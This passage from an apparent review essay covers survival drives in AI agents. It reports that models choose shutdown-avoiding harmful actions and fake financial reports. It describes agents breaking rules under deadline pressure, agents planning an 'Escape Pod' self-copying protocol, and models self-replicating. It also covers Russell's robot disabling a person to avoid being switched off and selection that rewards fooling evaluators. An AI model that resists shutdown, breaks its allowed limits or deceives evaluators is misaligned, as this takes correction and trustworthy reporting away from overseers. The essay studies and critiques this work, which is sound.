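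For a broader test, Lu and colleagues combined 20 fields of work, 10 roles for an AI system and 5 kinds of crisis into 1,000 scenarios. In each, the model can make a lawful choice that leads to its shutdown or a harmful one that keeps it running with little risk of detection. It chooses twice, once in "superficial thoughts" for users to see and once in "inner thoughts" that nobody will know. The table shows how often some of the 20 models made the harmful choice.

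| Model | Harmful public choice | Harmful "inner" choice | Refused to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.9% | 92.7% | 0.0% |
| Grok-4 | 2.7% | 68.2% | 17.8% |
| GLM-4.5 | 9.8% | 64.3% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.3% | 56.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.3% | 45.9% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 10.9% | 43.1% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.1% | 25.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.5% | 2.9% | 32.3% |
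| GPT-oss-120B | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.6% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that many models hide a willingness to do harm. The table is poor evidence for this, because asking a model for both public and secret thoughts encourages it to portray a hypocrite, and the model shows both sets to the experimenter anyway.

Later tests by Lu and colleagues suggest that the answer format matters a great deal. When three small models could give only one answer, Llama-3.1-8B made the harmful choice 4.1% of the time, compared with 45.9% for its "inner" choice, and Qwen3-8B did so 8.2% of the time, compared with 25.8%. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that asking for inner thoughts is an effective way to make responses harmful, and that they can't establish what a model really thinks.

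In another check, five models proposed their own actions in 50 scenarios instead of choosing between two options. The models proposed harmful actions in 70% to 94% of the scenarios, so they didn't need a ready-made harmful option. They still had to write both public and secret thoughts, however.

### Tested remedies

The simplest remedy was a warning in the financial task that the model would also lose its job if it didn't work fairly. GLM-4.5 then stopped inventing profits, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still invented them in all five runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 in four and the Qwen3 model in one. The warning countered one threat of dismissal with another, so the model still had a reason to cheat whenever cheating looked safer.

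Lu and colleagues also tried to change the models' behavior by altering their internal representations. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, and researchers can compare these numbers when the model writes in a self-preserving way and when it doesn't. The difference is called a persona vector. Subtracting some of this vector while the model writes should make it less self-preserving, and adding it should make it more so.

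When Lu and colleagues subtracted the vector at a moderate strength, Qwen3-8B's harmful choices fell from 8.8% to 3.1%. Adding it raised them to 29.2%. Subtracting it changed the other two models much less, from 3.7% to 2.5% and from 7.5% to 6.6%. At the second-highest steering strength, Qwen3-8B repeated itself endlessly in over 30% of cases. The method can influence self-preserving answers in one small model, but this doesn't establish that the model has a survival drive when nobody prompts it to write about survival.

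One addition to the prompt had an even larger effect, raising Qwen3-8B's harmful choices from 8.2% to 46.4%. It said that the model's mission mattered most and that after a shutdown the model could no longer help anyone and would be a "useless entity". Much of this text is Omohundro's argument in ordinary language, since it gives the model a goal and says that a shutdown would keep the model from achieving it. The model didn't have to work this out for itself, and the insult may have contributed too.

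### Similar lapses with no threat to survival

Models also break rules when nothing threatens their existence. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, gave agents tasks that were hard or impossible to complete within the rules. One agent had to get a user to Tokyo by nine in the morning without air travel. It searched for trains, found that the fastest would arrive five hours late, tried some alternatives and then booked a flight as an "exception". In the same situation without the urgency, the agent explained that no permitted route existed and refused.

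Jiang and Tang call this agentic pressure. They tested it in travel planning, web browsing, tool use and a medical setting, and measured the average share of rules that an agent followed at each step. They also measured how often the agent reached its goal or correctly refused an impossible task.

| Model | Rules followed, low pressure | Rules followed, high pressure | Success, low pressure | Success, high pressure |
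|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 60.9% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 12.2% | 11.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | 48.1% | 50.0% |

GPT-4o followed fewer rules under pressure and succeeded more often, which fits the idea that it traded rule-following for success. Gemini 2.5 Pro got worse at both, so a trade-off can't be the whole explanation. Jiang and Tang also report that more capable models wrote more elaborate excuses, but GPT-4o scored the excuses, including its own.

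Repeating the safety rules in the prompt didn't help GPT-4o, which then followed 51.1% of them under high pressure. When asked to check its own plan, it followed 52.9%. The most effective remedy was to hide signs of urgency and failure from the part of the agent that made the plans. This raised the share of rules followed from 46.8% to 55.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only from 54.5% to 56.1% for GPT-4o.

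Jiang, Luo and Tang (2026), in *Agentic Pressure*, describe the effect with a simple model:

*P* = σ(*M* · *W*/*r*)

*W* is the work needed to finish the task, *r* is the resource the agent has left, such as time or steps, and *M* is a multiplier for the user's urgency. The function σ describes how sensitive the model is. An agent with ten steps of work and 20 steps left has a ratio *W*/*r* of 0.5. If it wastes 15 steps on failed searches, the ratio rises to 2.

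The agent then chooses the action that minimizes *P* times the chance of failing, plus a penalty λ if the action breaks a rule. If obeying means certain failure and breaking the rule means certain success, the agent breaks the rule whenever *P* is greater than λ. Jiang and colleagues present the equations as a conceptual description and don't fit them to data.

In this model, a draining battery has the same effect as an approaching deadline, since both reduce *r*. The financial agent may have faked its reports for the same reason the travel agent booked a flight, namely that honest work was going to fail. To test whether the threat of dismissal has an effect of its own, an experimenter could give the same loss-making accounts to three groups of agents, where the first would face dismissal, the second would lose a bonus, and the third would only disappoint the board.

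### Agents that pay for their own thinking

In most simulations, an agent can think for as long as it likes at no cost to its energy. Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, charged agents for every token they generated (a token is a word or part of a word). The cost of a reply was

*C* = 0.015 · *T* · √*S*

where *T* is the number of tokens and *S* is the size of the model in billions of parameters. A thousand tokens cost a model of size 4 about 30 units of energy and one of size 9 about 45. Agents earned 200, 500 or 800 units by answering exam questions of increasing difficulty. An agent with no energy left stopped, and could start again only if another agent donated some.

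Five small language models shared a simulated world for up to 30 simulated days, with five runs per condition. All were told to stay active, but their other goal varied by condition. When each agent had to maximise its own energy, none ever donated any. The three smallest models survived every run, while the two larger ones lasted 14 and 5 days on average because they wrote more and used more energy per token.

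When the goal was the group's total energy, one of the small models used 29% of its actions to donate energy, mostly to revive the larger models. It ran out of energy in two of the five runs. The donations also served the group's goal poorly, because the larger models gained less than half the energy they used. The goal in the prompt could therefore lead an agent to give away energy it needed to survive, even though the prompt also named survival as its main motivation.

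Hansen and colleagues also let agents spend 10 units to make a job worthless for everyone. Only one model did this, four times in all, and only when competing. This doesn't conflict with the Sugarscape result, because killing a neighbour in that study gave the killer energy directly, while sabotage gave the saboteur none.

### Agents that have to earn real money

An agent on the internet could in principle earn money and buy its own computing. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give the condition for breaking even over a day or a week:

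E[*R*] ≥ *C*_model + *C*_tools + *C*_servers + *C*_fees + *C*_retries

The agent's expected income has to cover the cost of running the model, its tools and its servers, as well as payment fees and failed attempts. Even then, it depends on its host, who can switch it off however much money it has. It could escape this dependence by buying servers elsewhere and copying itself to them faster than others shut the copies down.

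Qu and colleagues think agents that sustain themselves are possible in the near term, but they found little evidence that any had done so for long. One agent reportedly published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, but income alone doesn't show that it made a profit. They also cite a 2025 benchmark in which leading agents completed only 2.5% of freelance projects to a professional standard. That figure is out of date, and they note that the cost of running models is falling quickly.

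In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) gave six agents real money to run on and left them on the open internet for about twelve weeks. The agents used newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Every call to a model reduced the agent's budget, and an empty budget counted as death. No agent earned enough to keep going on the starting balance of $600, so the researchers began paying an allowance of $15 a day. On day 85, an agent called sami sold a book of its essays for $5, the first money any of the agents had earned on its own.

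The agents failed partly because of their own limits and partly because websites blocked them with phone verification and CAPTCHAs. Masumori and colleagues found the agents much worse at finding useful work for themselves than at doing assigned work.

The agents spent effort on staying in operation. They designed an "Escape Pod" protocol, under which an encrypted copy of an agent could move elsewhere only after the group agreed that the agent's host had died. They also planned ways to prove to one another that they were the same agents as before. The researchers hadn't assigned any of this, so it may be unintended behaviour.

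However, Masumori and colleagues had changed the prompt in a way that encouraged this behavior. The software they built on came with an instruction not to pursue self-preservation, replication or power. In late April they removed that instruction and described the agents as "artificial life, living in the real world". Self-initiated activity then rose steeply, and they acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the new description from the agents' own tendencies. The agents could also read about the project online.

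The team saw no agent try to seize resources or get around its limits. This is mildly reassuring, but people monitored the agents, controlled their budgets and could stop any of them at any time. After the first weeks, the allowance also meant no agent had to earn money to stay alive.

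## Whether open-ended agents should be given a survival drive

The OpenLife agents did more on their own initiative after the researchers removed an instruction against self-preservation and described the agents as artificial life. Researchers disagree about whether agents in open-ended training should have a survival drive. Some think it would give machines a reason to care about what they do, or would lead them to keep developing new behaviour. Others expect it to make machines selfish and harder to switch off.

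### Machines with something to lose

Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio argue for a survival drive in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). Researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and Man and Damasio ask whose goals these are. They think an agent in an unpredictable world should have self-preservation as a goal of its own, as living things do. In animals with mental states, feelings express how well the body is doing and help regulate behaviour. A machine that had to keep its own condition within limits might develop something equivalent, and could use it to evaluate its actions. Their proposal draws on soft robotics, where engineers have made stretchable skins that repair themselves.

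Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), a group that includes Man and Damasio, turned this into an argument about safety. They say work on artificial empathy promotes sociopathic behaviour because it teaches machines to recognise or perform emotions but leaves out feeling. They conclude that AI must be artificially vulnerable as well as empathic. USC Dornsife, the college that publicised the work, adds that human sociopaths at least fear repercussions for themselves, while an AI has no pain or fear of death to restrain it.

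That comparison also counts against the proposal. Sociopaths are as vulnerable as anyone else but feel little concern for others, so vulnerability can't be enough to produce concern. Man's later experiment with Yoshida supports this, since their vulnerable agents shared food only when the designers made a partner's need count as the agent's own. Fear can restrain an agent without that concern, but only while somebody can punish it, and fear also gives the agent a reason to get where nobody can punish it.

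If the coupling accounts for most of the agent's helping, a designer could perhaps leave out the vulnerability and reward the agent for its partner's condition alone. Man and Damasio could answer that an agent needs a condition of its own to understand another's. To test this, an experimenter could give the same partner to two coupled agents, one that can run down and one that can't, and compare how well they help.

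### Survival pressure as a source of novelty

Some artificial life researchers value survival pressure because it can keep creating new problems to solve. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, conflict between hosts and parasites has repeatedly led digital organisms to evolve complex functions.

However, survival pressure often stops producing anything new. Hamon's ecology, for example, settled into a stable mix of foragers and travellers. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which language models copied themselves with heritable variation. The software around each model ran, trained and sampled it, much as a host cell copies a virus. Selection improved the copying but favoured nothing else, and most mutations were lethal. Once a lineage copied itself perfectly, it had no variation left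 and stopped evolving.

Novelty doesn't seem to require survival as the criterion either. Brant and Stanley's mazes and maze-solvers kept producing variety under a minimal criterion unrelated to staying alive. As with hosts and parasites, the two populations created problems for each other. A designer who wants novelty could try that first, and add energy and death only if it fails.

### Whether selection makes agents selfish

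In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that natural selection produces selfish behaviour, and that AI development isn't one of the limited situations in which altruism can evolve. He also argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the safety measures that people would otherwise apply. In his view, selfish AIs are more likely to take control from people, which leaves more room for selfishness. Hendrycks allows that unprecedented global coordination could prevent this outcome.

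By this argument, AIs that act to spread themselves will become common even if nobody builds in a survival drive, because the others won't last.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine*. They accept that the market discards unsuccessful AIs and keeps the best. But they argue that variation, inheritance and unequal success, the minimum conditions for natural selection, don't guarantee selfishness. Dog breeding meets all three conditions, yet it has made dogs docile because people decide which dogs breed. Boudry and Friederich compare today's AI to domesticated animals. They agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could be a grave danger if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

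*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly argues that people select AI systems for usefulness, which makes the systems submissive and inclined to flatter. It warns about chatbots that confirm a troubled user's beliefs and dismisses the fear that chatbots will want to dominate.

Both replies depend on people controlling which systems reproduce, and nobody controls this in an open-ended world like Hamon's. So even the more optimistic writers' arguments give a reason not to train capable agents by letting them live, breed and die without supervision.

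Luc Steels, who led the Brussels robot experiments, has since written about this danger with two biologists. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment. They argue that in ecosystems, selfish replication reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. Tierra fits this description. Parents in Taylor-Davies's simulated world did evolve to feed their young without anyone choosing which ones reproduced, but people are not the agents' relatives, so this result offers them little reassurance.

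They propose restricting replication, treating variants of a model as genetic material, and changing selection so that it disfavours deception. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) support the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but think regulators can't use it until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds. They want risk assessments to examine both what a model can do and whether the whole system around it can evolve.

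### How safe is a breeder?

Boudry accused Müller and colleagues of overstating how close the ecosystem scenario is. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) answers that breeding can go wrong too, because a breeder judges an AI by its behaviour, and tests of behaviour can easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure. Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt, or broke into other computers and copied themselves there. These abilities didn't come from evolution, but they could allow evolution to start outside human control.

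Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, concedes the point about testing and notes that animal breeders worked this way for thousands of years without understanding genetics. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because a hidden fault in a model is present in every copy, not confined to one household like a fault in a single dog.

Boudry's better argument is that a deployed language model only appears to deceive. A moth with false eyes on its wings benefits from fooling a bird, because moths that fool birds leave more offspring. The model gains nothing comparable, since its future copies don't depend on whether it misleads a user.

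*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) describes a condition under which this reassurance fails. In its model, AIs design their descendants, and people allocate resources to the designs according to a fitness function. The model replaces random mutation with a branching tree of possible designs, because an AI that designs its successor makes directed changes. If a design gains fitness from fooling human evaluators as well as from its real ability, selection favours both deception and ability.

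Suppose an honest design has a real ability of 10, and another has an ability of 8 but fools its evaluators into crediting it with 4 more. The second scores 12 and gets more resources. A third design, with an ability of 10 and the same skill at deception, scores 14 and beats both. Whether it gets copied then depends partly on fooling people, even though people still control reproduction. The Avida programs that evaded Ofria's test are a small example.

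Müller and colleagues also invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full certainty doesn't justify delaying protection against irreversible damage. Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm, and blames it for avoidable deaths from air pollution in countries that rejected nuclear power. But Boudry endorses Müller and colleagues' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents, so the two sides disagree more about how soon the danger will arrive than about what to do with agents that reproduce freely.

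### The robot that fetches coffee

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, argued that a machine has no survival instinct unless someone gives it one. They explain that natural selection gave animals both intelligence and the instinct to survive, but AI systems never went through it, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people choose. The argument is reasonable for systems that people design or train for a task, but it doesn't cover agents that are kept or eliminated by selection. If Zador and LeCun are right about where survival instincts come from, that kind of training is a good way to produce one.

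Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, objected in an online exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Like Omohundro, he argues that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay on. His example is a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch it off on the way, but the robot has a button that disables that person. The robot's best strategy is to press the button, however small the chance of a shutdown.

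Suppose the coffee is worth 1 point and the chance of a shutdown is 1%. The robot's expected score is 0.99 points if it leaves the person alone and 1 point if it presses the button. Zador replied that attacking people is risky, because they might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. If pressing the button carries a 5% chance of losing the coffee, the expected score for pressing it falls to 0.95 points, and the robot does better to leave the person alone.

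Both calculations are correct. Russell's shows that a machine can have a reason to prevent its own shutdown without any built-in instinct, and Zador's shows that other considerations can outweigh that reason. TurnTrout, in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, often agreed with Russell but found the exchange confused enough to mislead newcomers. The confusion arose partly because Russell was describing the best strategy in a model he had specified, while Zador was asking how likely such a situation is.

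LeCun also replied that a robot has no further reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. He said that designers would include safeguards in the objective and could correct the objective later, and that a second machine could neutralise one that went wrong. In his view, instrumental subgoals influence behaviour much less than hard-wired objectives do.

Two of these replies favour leaving a survival drive out. An open-ended agent never finishes its task, so it always has a reason to keep running. And if hard-wired objectives are stronger than other kinds, hard-wiring survival turns a fairly weak tendency into a strong one. LeCun himself said it would be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguards.

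Russell doubted that designers would get the safeguards right, noting that Facebook had chosen to maximise clicks and later had to stop. LeCun had cited the same change as evidence that people can correct an objective. Yoshua Bengio, who moderated, thought LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving such problems, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk.

### Safety in open-ended search

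Researchers who build open-ended systems have raised safety problems with them. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) ask whether people can control the creativity of such systems productively and predictably. Designers need open-ended search when they can't list every possible result in advance, which also means they can't know everything to forbid.

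Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, favour building open-ended systems but treat solving the safety problems as a minimum requirement. They argue that many of these problems already limit how useful the systems are. For instance, people have to be able to understand and use what a system discovers, so work on safety also makes the system more useful.

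Sheth and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI*. A system's initial rules can become outdated as it changes, and its values can shift too. They recommend guidelines that adapt along with the system, continuous testing, and both human and automated oversight. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) notes that an agent that is safe at first can become unsafe as it rewrites its model, memory or tools, which is a reason to test it continuously. For example, an agent that stores its experiences may accumulate memories that teach it to exploit flaws in its reward.

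When guidelines adapt to a system, the system's behaviour influences the rules it has to follow. A survival drive would make this problem worse. If breaking a guideline can end an agent's run, any way of weakening or evading the guideline helps the agent survive, and training will favour it.

### Survival as a constraint

Magnus Egerstedt and Gennaro Notomista, roboticists then at the Georgia Institute of Technology, found a way to keep a robot running by treating survival as a limit on what the robot may do rather than as its goal. *Robot ecology* (2018), by Egerstedt and colleagues, takes the idea from ecology, where the demands of a habitat shape an animal's behaviour.

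Their best-known robot is SlothBot, which moves along an overhead wire. Egerstedt's *Robot Ecology* presents it as a slow, energy-efficient environmental monitor. Notomista's *Design of robotic swarms for long-term environmental monitoring* (2023) gives climate-change ecology as the main application. A robot that has to watch a habitat for months can move slowly, but it must not run out of power somewhere out of reach.

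Notomista and Egerstedt (2018), in *Constraint-Driven Coordinated Control of Multi-Robot Systems*, describe the method. At each moment the robot chooses its motion *u* by solving a small problem:

minimise |*u*|² subject to a survival constraint and a task constraint

The robot therefore does as little as it can, and moves only when one of the constraints requires it. For survival, the designer defines a barrier function, which measures the energy the robot has to spare:

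*h* = *E* − *E*ₘᵢₙ − *R*

*E* is the charge in the battery, *E*ₘᵢₙ is the minimum charge the robot should have, and *R* is a reserve for the trip to the charger. *Resilience and Energy-Awareness in Constraint-Driven-Controlled Multi-Robot Systems* (2022) defines this reserve as an upper bound on the energy the trip needs, so it grows with distance. The robot is safe as long as *h* stays at or above zero.

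A robot that reacted only when *h* reached zero might already be driving the wrong way at speed. The constraint therefore limits how fast *h* may fall:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

Because α is a positive constant, the robot is allowed to use its spare energy quickly when it has plenty, but only more slowly as it runs out. When *h* = 0, the spare energy must not fall any further.

*Persistification of Robotic Tasks* (Notomista and Egerstedt, 2019) uses a version that is easy to add to an existing robot. The task's program computes a motion, and the robot makes the smallest change to it that satisfies the survival constraint.

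### A worked example

For example, a robot might move in a straight line towards or away from its charger, at no more than 0.5 metres a second. It uses one unit of energy per second, so returning at top speed uses 2 units per metre. The designer reserves 4 units per metre to be careful, and sets *E*ₘᵢₙ at 10 and α at 0.1 per second.

If *v* is the robot's speed away from the charger, its spare energy changes by −1 − 4*v* each second, because it uses one unit and has to add to the reserve as it moves away. The constraint then becomes

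*v* ≤ (0.1*h* − 1)/4

The table shows what happens when the robot is 10 metres from the charger and its task is to move away at 0.3 metres a second. The reserve there is 40 units.

| Battery | Spare energy *h* | Highest permitted speed away (m/s) | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 30 | 0.5 | Moves away at 0.3, as the task requires |
| 70 | 20 | 0.25 | Moves away at 0.25 |
| 60 | 10 | 0 | Stops |
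| 55 | 5 | −0.125 | Returns at 0.125 |
| 50 | 0 | −0.25 | Returns at 0.25 |

In the last row, the robot needs 40 seconds to cover the 10 metres and uses 40 units on the way, so it arrives with the minimum of 10. The battery level at which it turns back depends on how far it is from home, unlike the fixed threshold in the Johns Hopkins robots.

The constraint has no effect in the first row, because the robot gains nothing by hoarding more energy than it needs for the trip.

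In the 2018 experiment, six small robots spread out to monitor an area while avoiding two others that served as moving obstacles. Each of the six had a simulated battery and went through two charging cycles, and none fell below the minimum charge. This is good evidence that the method works when the designers' model is accurate. But each robot had its own charging station, so the experiment didn't test what happens when robots compete for energy, as they did in Brussels.

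### What the robot gives up

When the task and the survival constraint conflict, the 2018 controller compromises on the task. It can fall short of the task by an amount δ, with a penalty of δ², but it must fully meet the energy constraint. Notomista and Egerstedt call this "trading task execution for survivability".

The loss can be large. If the robot in the example leaves the charger with a full battery of 200 units and travels at 0.3 metres a second, the constraint stops it after about 24 metres. At top speed in both directions, it could go more than 47 metres and return with its minimum charge. The robot never reaches places between those distances, although it physically could. A smaller reserve would extend its reach but leave less margin for a headwind or a worn battery.

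The constraint also brings the robot back when it would be better to use up its charge, as can be the case for Wawerla and Vaughan's mine-rescue robot. A designer can allow for this by relaxing the energy constraint somewhat and making the task strict, but has to decide beforehand which jobs are worth losing a robot for.

Two strict constraints can also conflict. If a person stands in the only path to the charger, the robot may have no way both to keep its distance and to preserve its energy reserve. The designer has to specify which constraint takes priority. A robot that works near people should presumably keep its distance, even if its battery runs out.

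The guarantee depends on how accurately the energy needed is estimated. In the 2019 version, Notomista and Egerstedt assume that the battery always drains at its fastest possible rate, so any error should leave the robot with more charge than predicted. They compared their battery model with measurements from a solar-powered robot over 24 hours. *Energy Sufficiency in Unknown Environments via Control Barrier Functions* (2023) deals with the error that arises when the way back is not a straight line. Its controller moves a target point along a planned path as the energy falls, and makes the robot follow it. These methods only address running out of energy, so they would not have saved Tilden's solar-powered robots from the desert heat at Yuma.

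Applying the method to open-ended agents raises further problems. These controllers choose only the next movement, so they can't plan to disable a person or guard a charger. But an agent that learns and plans ahead could discover that keeping others away from the charger gives it more time to work. The constraint removes the reward for extra energy, but Russell's argument still applies to the agent's other goals.

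The other problem is that a survival constraint produces no novelty. With no task, the robot in the example would sit still until its spare energy fell to 10, return to the charger and stay there. To keep learning, such an agent needs another reason to leave the charger.
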